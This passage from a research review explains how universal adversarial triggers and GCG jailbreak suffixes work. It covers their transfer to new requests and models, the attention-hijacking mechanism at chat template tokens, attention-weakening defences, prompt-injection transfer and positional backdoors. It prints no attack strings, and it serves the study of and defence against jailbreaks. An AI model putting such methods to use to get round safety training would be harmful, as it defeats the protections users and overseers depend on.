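For "why" questions, nearly all of the attack's success depends on the surrounding words and their order. For "when" questions, a date alone works on more than a quarter of questions, and adding shuffled words around it weakens the attack. Several word orders still work, since some individual shuffles did almost as well as the original, with a best result of 38.0% for "when".

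Moving the trigger to the end cut the rates for "who" and "when" by more than half. The rise for "why" is only about nine questions, which could be chance. The trigger's words stayed the same, so its position matters on the larger question types. But Wallace and colleagues didn't test the false answer alone at the end, so we can't tell whether this is a position effect or an interaction between position and the trigger's wording. The search had also optimised the triggers for the front.

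Word associations explain less here than in SNLI. When Wallace and colleagues surrounded the false answers with words that have a high PMI with the question type, even the best of 20 random selections did little better than the false answer alone on most types. The results better fit a shortcut in which the model picks a span that looks like the right type of answer, and the trigger supplies one. When they reduced every question to its question word, such as "who?", the triggers succeeded on 96% of "why" questions and 100% of the others.

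### Transformers and the geometric account

Triggers also work on transformer classifiers. Song and colleagues applied triggers from their LSTM to BERT, a transformer, and its accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) optimised triggers directly on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Five tokens lowered its test accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten tokens lowered it to 0.4%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 10% with five tokens and 1.6% with ten.

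Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, attacked a transformer that flags unfair clauses in terms of service. They split the data by contract, so no contract had clauses in more than one of the training, search and test sets. Inserting an optimised eight-token trigger in the middle of a clause cut accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. Inserting the eight words most strongly associated with fair clauses in the training data, chosen without any search, cut it to about 60%, so associations with the label explain only part of the weakness.

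Xu and colleagues also found that triggers worked best at the beginning of a clause. They suggest that the model may pay more attention to the beginning. But the insertion point was a setting in their trigger search, so the triggers could differ between positions, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. Subhash and colleagues looked at DistilBERT's attention weights and found no conclusive evidence that trigger tokens receive disproportionate attention.

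Subhash and colleagues propose a geometric explanation instead. Texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together. A trigger that looks like gibberish to a person may have a vector in the same region as the text the attacker wants the model to produce. The model would then continue as if the trigger were meaningful text of that kind.

They tested this only on text generation, using GPT-2 and a trigger that Wallace and colleagues had optimised to produce racist text. They compared the trigger and three variants with nine other groups of texts, including the racist sentences used in the search, other racist sentences and harmless ones. For each text, they averaged the token vectors from GPT-2's final layer into one 768-number vector. They then reduced these vectors to between 3 and 250 dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and measured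 the distances between them. On average, the trigger and its variants were closest to the racist sentences.

Two more triggers, one for the claim that the Earth is flat and one against vaccination, were also close to their target texts. But they were close to sentences arguing the opposite too, so the distances may reflect the topic more than the message. All three triggers contain words about their topic, which could bring their vectors near sentences on that topic whether or not the attack works. Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture. They tried two other reduction methods and presented UMAP because they found it the most useful.

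Subhash and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the racist trigger's four words. Only six produced coherent racist text, and five of those six ended with the same word. If the trigger works because it is close to racist sentences, those six orders should be closer to such sentences than the 18 that failed. They don't report this comparison.

They also did not test whether other vectors from the same region have the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this for images by drawing random vectors from the shared directions. Gao and Oates (2019) came closer to this for text classifiers. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack*, they found a single small vector that causes errors when added to the embedding of every token.

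## Adversarial suffixes found on one request and tested on hundreds

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. One common kind adds an adversarial suffix, a short string of apparently meaningless tokens, after the request. Many of these suffixes come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Like the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues, GCG uses gradients to choose token replacements. It looks for replacements that make an agreeing reply more likely.

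The trigger searches averaged the loss over many sentences, but a GCG search can use a single request, and then it doesn't select for suffixes that work on other requests. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested how often such suffixes work on other requests anyway. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, each optimised on one request. They then added every suffix to each of 741 harmful requests, for about 900,000 prompts.

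Most of the suffixes worked on at least 15 of the 741 requests (2%), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call a suffix's success rate its "universality", even when the rate is low. Only suffixes at the top of that range work on most requests.

The 1,200 suffixes came from 300 searches, because Ben-Tov and colleagues also sampled suffixes from intermediate steps. Two suffixes from the same search may share many tokens, so the collection provides less independent evidence than 1,200 separate searches would. The 741 requests include the one on which each suffix was optimised, which can add at most 0.13 percentage points to that suffix's success rate.

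In a smaller experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues ran GCG three times on each of ten requests and tested the suffixes only on requests outside those ten. The average success rate was 11.2% on Gemma2-2B, 2.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 35.1% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Input transfer evidently depends a great deal on the model.

Ball and colleagues observed on four other open models that a suffix can fail on the request it was found on but work on others, which makes its transfer gap negative.

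### Grader errors and near-duplicate requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues had 900,000 replies, too many to read, so they scored them with a classifier from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The classifier rates how well each reply fulfils the harmful request, from 0 to 1. They counted scores of at least 0.65 as successes, scores of at most 0.35 as failures, and anything in between as borderline. The model always generated its most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

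Classifier errors matter most for weak suffixes. If the classifier wrongly counted 2% of refusals as successes, a suffix that never works would score 2%, the threshold that most of the suffixes exceeded. A suffix that works on 40% of requests would score 41.2%, which is only slightly too high. If the classifier instead missed a tenth of the real successes, that suffix would score 36%.

Ball and colleagues checked their grader, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, against a research assistant's labels for 2,000 replies. The two disagreed on 27 of them (1.35%). That figure can't serve as a correction here, because the grader is different and more than a quarter of the replies in their sample were successes. But errors of about that size would make it hard to tell whether a result is above or below a threshold of 2%.

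Another kind of error occurs when a model agrees to help and then writes about something else. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes this in two larger Qwen2.5 models, whose replies turned to subjects such as fitness tips. Their average StrongREJECT scores on the search requests were only 0.049 and 0.026, but a grader that only looks for refusals would have counted these replies as successes.

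The same paper reports a suffix for Llama-3.1-8B, optimised on 25 requests together. Its average harmfulness score, which differs from a success rate, was 0.286 on those requests and 0.281 on held-out ones, so there was practically no transfer gap.

Near-duplicate requests are a separate problem. Of Ben-Tov and colleagues' 741 requests, 520 come from AdvBench, a collection with many repeated themes. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) note in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that 25 AdvBench requests contain the word "bomb". If a suffix optimised on one of these worked on all 25 and on nothing else, it would score 3.4% on the 741 requests and pass the 2% mark without working on any new subject.

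Repetition can't so easily explain the strongest suffixes' results, since even a 20% success rate means 148 requests. But it makes those rates less certain, because 25 versions of one question provide less information than 25 different questions. As with several photographs of one scene, the remedy is to keep similar requests on the same side of the split.

Ball and colleagues tested whether the similarity of two requests predicts whether a suffix will carry over from one to the other. For each of their four models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests. Similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in transfer on every model. However, their requests cover ten categories of risk, so they may include few near-duplicates. We therefore can't tell from this result how much the repeated AdvBench requests matter.

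### The end of the prompt as a boundary

A chat system puts fixed template tokens around each user message. The tokens before the message mark the start of the user's turn, and those after it mark the start of the reply. Because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, only the template tokens after the message can contain information about the request and the suffix.

The model predicts the first word of its reply from the final vector at the last template token, so the request and the suffix can affect that word only through this position. From the second word on, the reply's own tokens can also attend to the request and the suffix. But by then the first word has often determined whether the model refuses, because refusals tend to open with words such as "Sorry" and the model continues from there. Qi and colleagues, whose work Ben-Tov and colleagues build on, found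 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that models rely on the closing template tokens when they refuse. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens. For every attention head, they added up the attention from the last position to the request and, separately, to the closing template tokens. They then compared these totals between the harmful and harmless versions.

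The study covered six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. On harmful requests, attention shifted from the request to the template tokens. The paired requests had equal lengths, so the template tokens sat at the same positions in both. The shift must therefore come from the content of the requests rather than from position.

To test whether the decision to refuse depends on the template tokens, an experimenter has to change what happens at those tokens and observe the reply, because attention weights don't prove that it does.

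### Attention knockout

One such intervention, attention knockout, removes a connection between two groups of tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues applied it to 1,000 prompts on which a suffix had succeeded.

For each prompt, the researchers ran the model again with the attention scores between the template tokens' queries and the suffix's keys set to minus infinity in every layer, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The template tokens therefore received no information from the suffix, but the reply's tokens could still attend to it. The researchers then graded the new reply and calculated the share of successes that had become failures.

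Cutting the connection from the suffix to the template tokens almost always ended the attack. Cutting other connections, such as the one from the suffix to the first words of the reply, did so only occasionally.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the suffix works only by producing an agreeing first word. If so, removing the connection would make the attack fail because the model would open with a refusal and continue it. They repeated the knockout while forcing the reply to start with blank spaces, random punctuation or a word of agreement, and nearly all the attacks still failed.

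They also tried a whole agreeing phrase as the opening. Even then, the knockout stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The suffix must therefore contribute something beyond the opening words, although a longer opening replaces part of its effect.

Knockout results are hard to interpret because reducing the suffix's weight to zero also increases the weights of the remaining tokens, keeping the total at one. The template tokens then take in none of the suffix and more of the harmful request, and either change could restore the refusal.

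### Activation patching

Knockout shows that an attack needs a particular connection. Researchers use activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of the model into another, to test whether the information passing through that connection is enough for the attack to work.

Leong and colleagues give a general definition. Let m(x) be a measurement on the model's output for input x, such as the probability that it complies. Let r be an internal vector that the model computes while processing x, and r′ the corresponding vector for a different input. The effect of the patch is

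m(x with r replaced by r′) − m(x).

The experimenter runs the model on the second input and saves r′, then runs it on x and replaces r with r′ at the same layer and position. The model computes the rest as usual. If the probability of complying rises from 5% to 65%, the effect is 60 percentage points.

Leong and colleagues left the text of harmful requests unchanged but copied vectors from harmless requests into the model's processing of them. The model was much more likely to start complying when the vectors came from the template tokens than when they came from the request itself.

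Ben-Tov and colleagues asked instead whether patching could turn a failed attack into a successful one. They used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same request, but one had a suffix that had failed and the other had a suffix that had succeeded. They saved the vectors that attention added to the closing template tokens in each layer of the successful run, then ran the failed prompt with these vectors in place of its own.

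In most pairs, the failed attack now succeeded. Copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply as well raised the share of successes slightly. Both prompts in a pair had the same request, so the copied vectors could differ from the original ones only because of the suffix. In the remaining pairs, copying the outputs at the template tokens was not enough, and the successful suffix may have depended partly on direct connections to the reply.

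### The dominance score

These interventions treat the connection as either present or absent. To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues needed to measure how much each one contributes. Attention weights alone can mislead, since models often attend heavily to the first token whatever its meaning. A token's effect also depends on the vector it contributes.

In each layer, the attention output at the last template token is a sum of vectors, one from every token it attends to. Call the vector from token i yᵢ and the sum y. For a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, the dominance score is

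D(T) = (Σ yᵢ) · y / ‖y‖², with the sum over the tokens i in T.

The score measures how far the group's contribution extends in the direction of the total, relative to the total's length. Suppose y is (3, 4), with the suffix contributing (3, 3) and the request (0, 1). The squared length of y is 25, so the suffix scores (3 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.84 and the request scores (0 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 25 = 0.16. The scores of all tokens add to one, but a single group can score below zero or above one if contributions point in opposite directions.

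Ben-Tov and colleagues added suffixes of about 20 tokens to 30 harmful requests. These included GCG suffixes, random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions and hand-written demands that the reply begin in a certain way. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes' dominance was more than 1.5 times that of the other kinds. The request's own dominance was correspondingly low, especially in successful attacks.

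All these suffixes stood in the same place, right before the closing template tokens, so position alone is not enough to give a suffix such a large influence. Its tokens also matter, and their order can be essential. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens of their Jev suffixes, the shuffled versions changed no held-out decisions. None of these tests moved the suffix away from the end.

### Dominance and input transfer

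Suffixes with greater dominance also tend to work on more requests. For 350 GCG suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged each suffix's dominance score in one layer over a set of requests and compared this average with its success rate on the 741 requests. In layer 20, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), where 1 would mean that the two measures rank the suffixes identically and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, the correlation in layer 21 was 0.62.

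Squaring 0.55 gives 0.30, so dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks. The confidence interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because some of the suffixes come from the same searches.

Choosing the best of many layers can inflate a correlation. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the layers on ten requests and found similar correlations at layer 20 on another 20 requests. This tests the result on new requests but not on new suffixes, since the suffixes were the same both times.

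High dominance could also be a result of an attack's success rather than a cause, if a model that is about to comply processes the prompt differently. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only prompts that the model had refused. The suffixes that worked on more of the other requests still had higher dominance in these failed attempts.

Changing the search provided stronger evidence. When Ben-Tov and colleagues favoured suffixes that received more attention from the template tokens, the average success rate on held-out requests rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the change from 35.1% to 38.6% was about as large as the stated uncertainty. These results make it likely that a suffix's influence on the template tokens is one cause of its transfer to new requests.

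Ball and colleagues studied the same region of the prompt with a different measure. They averaged the model's vectors at the end of the prompt separately for harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is called the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it suppresses refusals. For each suffix, Ball and colleagues measured how far it moved a request's vector back along this direction.

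This "suffix push" predicted success on other requests in all four models. With the other measured factors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5-3B and about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. On Vicuna-13B, an older chat model, the request mattered more than the suffix push. Requests whose vectors pointed less strongly in the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak with any suffix.

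It is partly unsurprising that the push predicts the outcome, because a model whose internal state has moved away from refusal is already less likely to refuse. Dominance is further from the outcome, but it helps explain the push, because when a suffix supplies most of the attention output, the harmful request contributes less. The two measures come from different models and suffixes, so this explanation still needs to be tested by measuring both on the same prompts.

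### Weakening the connection as a defence

If attacks depend on a strong connection from the suffix to the template tokens, weakening that connection should stop them. A defender doesn't know which tokens in a prompt belong to a suffix, or whether there is one, so Ben-Tov and colleagues considered every contribution from the user's tokens to the closing template tokens. They reduced each of the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of its size, which requires no retraining.

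They tested each model on 1,500 GCG prompts, chosen so that 60% of the attacks succeeded without the defence. They also measured normal performance with two benchmarks. AlpacaEval gives the share of 805 harmless instructions on which an automatic judge prefers the model's reply to a reference model's. MMLU consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. In the table, each cell gives the percentage without and with the defence:

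| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

The defence more than halved the attacks' success on every model and lowered scores by at most 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and one point on MMLU. It also reworded harmless replies a fair amount, though Ben-Tov and colleagues call the change minimal. The reworded replies' overlap with the originals averaged between 0.55 and 0.70, where 1 means identical.

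All the suffixes in this test came from searches against undefended models. An attacker who knew about the defence could search against the defended model instead, and might find suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker connections. The table doesn't show how well the defence would work against such an attacker.

Leong and colleagues try to make refusals depend less on the boundary. They trained classifiers to detect harmful content from the vectors at the template tokens, and found that these also work on the vectors of the reply. The defence can therefore check a reply as the model generates it and steer the model's internal state if harmful content appears. A suffix that has altered the template tokens doesn't automatically escape this check. Leong and colleagues report that the defence significantly reduced the success of attacks.

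### New requests and new models

Ben-Tov and colleagues' results come from three small models released in 2024, and they ran the knockout and patching experiments only on Gemma2-2B. The same mechanism may not exist in larger or newer models. Results for transferring suffixes to another model also differ sharply from those for applying them to new requests.

Meade and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer in 2024, using 13 open models. They optimised suffixes on 25 requests from a varied subset of AdvBench and held out the subset's other 25 for testing. They measured how much the suffixes increased the share of harmful replies compared with the same requests without a suffix. The comparison matters because some models answer some harmful requests even without an attack. Koala-7B did so on 32% of AdvBench requests.

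For four models fine-tuned for safety on example replies, the increase was larger on the held-out requests than on the search requests. Each set had only 25 requests, so each request counts for four percentage points, and chance or a slightly easier held-out set could explain the difference. The suffixes also worked on three other collections of requests, including requests for hate speech, but less well on a fourth.

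Meade and colleagues point out that all these collections contain requests of similar length. A longer request would put the suffix at a later position and give the template tokens more text besides the suffix to attend to. Suffixes that transfer well between short requests may therefore transfer less well to long ones.

Transfer between models was inconsistent. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, two models with weaker safety training, worked on some models of the same kind. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, which were all trained on preferences between replies. Suffixes didn't transfer between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in either direction. The paper's title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, refers to this failure between models and doesn't contradict the successful transfer to new requests.

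Some of the failures arose because the search sometimes found weak suffixes. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B raised that model's share of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average, so they were unlikely to work on other models. Meade and colleagues graded replies with Llama Guard, which checked only whether a reply was harmful, not whether it answered the request, so some replies counted as successes may have been off topic.

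*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) avoids the first problem by counting only cases in which the suffix had worked on the model it was found on, Qwen3-4B. The paper tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so a suffix succeeds only if the target follows the planted instruction. Success rates ranged from about 22% to 36% on other Qwen models but were below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all commercial models from 2025.

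Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception. Suffixes optimised for a single task succeeded on it in 1.9% of cases, and the paper's "universal" suffixes succeeded in 7.7%. Low rates on commercial models are hard to interpret because the companies may filter inputs and outputs without saying so, as Meade and colleagues noted about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A filter may have blocked a failed suffix before it reached the model.

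## Learned position embeddings and shifted sentences

A suffix that follows a longer request sits at later positions, so in a model with learned position embeddings, the input vector of every suffix token changes. Whether this matters depends on how the position embeddings affect the attention scores.

### The four terms of an attention score

Let xᵢ be the embedding of the token at position i and pᵢ the position embedding, both written as rows. The input to the first layer is xᵢ + pᵢ. With W_Q and W_K for the matrices that produce queries and keys, the attention score before the division by √d is

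(xᵢ + pᵢ) W_Q W_Kᵀ (xⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ.

With M short for W_Q W_Kᵀ, this expands to

xᵢMxⱼᵀ + xᵢMpⱼᵀ + pᵢMxⱼᵀ + pᵢMpⱼᵀ.

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) calls the four terms word-to-word, word-to-position, position-to-word and position-to-position correlations. The word-to-word term depends only on the two tokens, not on their positions. The word-to-position term depends on the token at i and the position j, so a comma could put extra attention on position 0 whatever token is there. The position-to-word term depends on the position i and the token at j, so a query from position i can add to the score of certain tokens wherever they occur.

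The position-to-position term does not depend on the tokens. For each pair of positions, it is a constant that the model learned in training. If this constant is large for some position j, any token there receives extra attention.

If an attacker controls the token at position j, replacing it changes only the two terms that contain xⱼ, and moving it changes the terms that contain pⱼ. No term contains both, so the effects of content and position add up in this score. Because softmax turns sums into products, a positional advantage of 2 over another token multiplies the ratio of their attention weights by e², or about 7.4, whatever the tokens are.

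The expansion is exact only in the first layer, and only if the model doesn't normalise the vectors before computing queries and keys. In later layers, each vector already mixes information from many tokens and positions.

A small example shows how strong the position-to-position term can be. Suppose W_Q and W_K are identity matrices and the same token, with embedding (1, 0), occupies positions 0, 1 and 2. The position embeddings are p₀ = (0, 3) and p₁ = p₂ = (0, 1), so the three inputs are (1, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 1).

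From position 2, the unscaled score for position 0 is 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4, and for position 1 it is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The word-to-word term adds 1 to both scores, the mixed terms are zero, and the position-to-position term adds 3 to the first score and 1 to the second. Position 0 therefore gets e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 88%, of the attention shared between the first two positions, even though their tokens are identical.

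Content can make up for a bad position. A token with embedding (3, 0) at position 1 would also score 4. But the ordinary token (1, 0) reaches that score at position 0, so an experimenter who tested strings only at position 0 could mistake the effect of position for an effect of wording.

If the three tokens instead have position numbers 1, 2 and 3, and p₃ is also (0, 1), every score from the last token is 2, so its attention is equal across the tokens. The text and the distances between tokens are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the position numbers.

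*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* plotted the terms in trained models and found no strong correlation between words and absolute positions. It therefore proposes dropping the mixed terms and using separate matrices for words and positions. *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression* (2021) removed terms one at a time and found that removing either mixed term affected the model, so these terms have some use even if they are weak. Removing the term with position in the query led to lower perplexity than removing the one with position in the key, but also to a lower multilingual score. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, so lower is better.)

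### Sentences with later position numbers

In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) applied the same shift to real models. They left each sentence unchanged and raised the position numbers of all its tokens by the same amount k. With k = 100, the sentence starts at position 101 instead of 1. If a model used only the distances between tokens, its output would stay the same.

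The tests covered 11 models with learned position embeddings: two sizes each of RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2, and five sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. RoBERTa learns to fill in missing words and attends in both directions. GPT-2 and OPT predict the next token under a causal mask. BART combines a bidirectional encoder with a causal decoder.

At first, all the models did badly on shifted sentences. Results improved considerably when Sinha and colleagues left the special token that opens the input at its usual position, and improved again when they put an end-of-sentence token before the sentence. The published results use this arrangement, so they understate the damage from shifting every token. The improvements also suggest that the opening token itself matters, perhaps because it acts as an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning.

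One test used BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. Shifting the sentences sharply reduced the scores of every model family except RoBERTa, and causal models did particularly badly. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity when unshifted. Attention patterns also changed drastically in all of GPT-2's layers, but much less in RoBERTa's.

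Sinha and colleagues then gave the OPT models six tasks as prompts, including common-sense reasoning, school science questions and recognising paraphrases. When the prompt contained no worked examples, accuracy on five of the six tasks fell sharply with larger shifts. With five examples in the prompt, the losses were smaller, from 2% to 40%. Results were stable only on the paraphrase task, MRPC, and even there the larger models lost accuracy.

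Larger models generally lost more performance when sentences were shifted. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model must see words in many combinations of positions to learn that only relative distance matters, and that larger models may need more data for this.

Accuracy did not fall steadily as the shift grew, and many prompts worked best at a later starting position. For instance, the 13-billion-parameter OPT did best on RTE, an entailment task, at a shift of 300. Sinha and colleagues think some shifts may reach a "sweet spot" where biases from training help the model. Chance could also explain these results. RTE has only 277 test questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of three percentage points. The best of many shifts will often be non-zero even if all are equally good.

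The last experiment fine-tuned eight of the smaller models on three classification tasks with shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300, then tested each model at all four shifts. Performance dropped when the test shift differed from the training shift. Models trained and tested at the same non-zero shift also did worse than models trained and tested with no shift, so overfitting to one set of position numbers doesn't explain the whole drop.

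In ordinary text, a token at position 300 has 299 tokens before it, but in the shift test it may have only a few. A causal model then gets conflicting information about position, because the position embeddings are those of a token deep inside a long text, while the causal mask leaves only a few tokens to attend to. Sinha and colleagues also suspect a mismatch of this kind. RoBERTa has no causal mask, which may be why it performed better.

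An attacker who writes 100 words in front of a sentence moves it without leaving such a gap, so the losses in the shift test may overstate the harm of moving a sentence in practice. But the added words can also influence the model, which is why Sinha and colleagues left them out.

Another example of the effect uses GPT-2-medium, which continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". After a shift of about ten positions, it continues with "the" instead. But the shifted version also starts with two special tokens that the original lacks, so we can't attribute the change to the shift alone. "The" is also a grammatical continuation.

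In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) shifted the same sentence and two others by up to ten positions in GPT-2. The probabilities of the next tokens changed, but the most probable token stayed the same for moderate shifts. So small shifts don't always break a model with learned position embeddings, but three sentences are too few to tell how often they do.

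### Dimensions that carry position

The model adds position embeddings only at the input, but traces of them persist in every layer. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2021) examined the 768-dimensional vectors that the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa compute for tokens in film reviews and online questions. Dimension 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of BERT's 3.68 million vectors. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 had the highest value in every vector, and dimension 77 had the lowest in 88.2% of them.

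Luo and colleagues found the same outliers in the position embeddings. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 has the highest value in 99.8% of the position embeddings from the fourth position on. In BERT, only the embedding of the first position has its minimum in dimension 557, and the token embeddings don't have this pattern.

Luo and colleagues point to layer normalisation to explain how an outlier at BERT's first position ends up in every token's vector. This step rescales each vector and multiplies every dimension by a trained factor that is the same for all tokens. In each of the first three layers, the normalisation after attention has its largest factor at dimension 557. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to preserve this dimension because it contains useful information about position.

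To test the connection, they trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector. The classifier was almost perfect in the lowest three layers and became less accurate in higher layers. They measured each dimension's contribution to the prediction as the absolute value of its weight times its value, and the outliers contributed more than the average dimension. However, this measure gives higher scores to dimensions with large values, so an outlier with the same value at every position could score highly without carrying any information about position.

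Luo and colleagues got better evidence by training two RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia, one with position embeddings and one without. In the model with position embeddings, 82.6% of the vectors had their highest value in the same dimension, this time number 81, while the other model had no such outliers.

But the model without position embeddings was also much worse overall, with a perplexity of 354.0 compared to 4.3 for the model with them. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so without position embeddings it treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The outliers could be missing because this model learned so little about language.

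Setting the outlier dimensions to zero made the vectors of randomly chosen words, which had been similar, point in nearly unrelated directions. It also slightly improved scores on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. Performance on three supervised tasks didn't change. A few dimensions can therefore dominate a measure of similarity with little effect on what the model can do.

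This matters when researchers use distances between vectors to explain attacks, as Subhash and colleagues proposed for triggers. Two texts may seem close because of dimensions related to position rather than meaning. Researchers can check for this by removing those dimensions, or by splitting the vectors into a part for position and a part for context.

### Training with random shifts

Varying the position numbers in training can make a model less dependent on them. Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) trained a translation model this way in *SHAPE*. Each time a text came up in training, they added the same random number between 0 and 500 to the position numbers of all its tokens. They added nothing in testing. Because the shift didn't change the distances between tokens, the model could rely on those distances in training but not on the absolute position numbers.

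They joined ten English sentences into one input, moved the first sentence to the end and measured how well each model translated it into German. Their measure, BLEU, scores the overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Moving the sentence lowered an ordinary model's score by 8.07 points, from 28.81 to 20.74. The model trained with random shifts lost only 1.45 points, from 28.51 to 27.06. The test used 10,000 training examples, so unfamiliar sentences can't explain the drop.

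The moved sentence also comes after the other nine instead of before them, so its context changes along with its position. A second test avoided this by adding 100, 250 or 500 to every position number in the same text. The encoder's vectors stayed almost the same in the model trained with random shifts, with cosine similarities close to 1, but changed more in the ordinary model.

Random shifts changed training speed by no more than about 1% and barely changed the score on normal test sentences, which was 30.49 with shifts and 30.46 without. On a test that included sentences longer than any in training, shifts raised the score from 29.22 to 29.80.

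Kiyono and colleagues used fixed position vectors built from sines and cosines, so the ordinary model's loss shows that dependence on absolute position isn't limited to learned embeddings. Random shifts are just as easy to apply to learned embeddings, but the model needs trained vectors for all the extra positions. They didn't test whether random shifts work equally well with learned embeddings.

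### Perturbations tuned at one position

All four studies tested shifts or traces of position in ordinary text, and none tested an attack. They still suggest one way a perturbation tuned at one position could fail at another.

Suppose an attacker optimises a 20-token suffix on ten-token requests, so that the suffix occupies positions 10 to 29, counting from 0. After a 60-token request, it occupies positions 60 to 79. With learned position embeddings, all 20 input vectors then differ from those in the search. The fine-tuning experiment of Sinha and colleagues is the closest parallel, because weights that worked at one shift worked less well at another.

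A drop in success on held-out requests can therefore be partly a position effect if those requests are longer than the search requests. To isolate the position effect, an experimenter can first test held-out requests with the same number of tokens as the search requests, then longer ones. The size of this effect for real suffixes is unknown, but GPT-2's stable predictions under small shifts suggest that it may be minor when the lengths are similar.

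Training with random shifts removes weaknesses tied to particular position numbers, but it may not make attacks less dangerous, because it may also make attacks based on content easier to reuse. If a model's output doesn't depend on absolute position, a request and suffix that succeed together at the start of the input will also succeed 100 positions later, provided the text before them makes no difference. Park and colleagues similarly argue that the less an image classifier depends on position, the more shifted copies of a universal perturbation work.

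An attacker who controls training can attack through position alone. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built hidden triggers that respond to positional information and require no change to the text.

### In-context regression under attack

He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, directly analyse position encoding under attack in a setting small enough for mathematical proofs. Each prompt contains t worked examples, each with a vector x of d numbers and an answer y, followed by a query vector without an answer. The answers follow the rule y = μ · x, with a new hidden vector μ for every prompt. The model has to infer the rule from the examples and apply it to the query, a task called in-context regression.

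Their transformer has one layer and one attention head, and it adds a trainable vector at each position. The order of the examples doesn't affect the right answer, so information about order doesn't help the model. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studies a similar model without position encoding, in which the position of the attacker's example in the prompt makes no difference.

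He and Xing's attacker may change the x vectors in the examples and the query, but not the answers. The whole change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, must not exceed ε. The adversarial loss is the largest squared error that the attacker can cause within this limit.

The analysis concerns the generalisation gap, which is the model's average loss on new prompts minus its average loss on the training prompts. The attacker computes a new perturbation for each prompt, so the results can't show whether a fixed perturbation transfers to new inputs.

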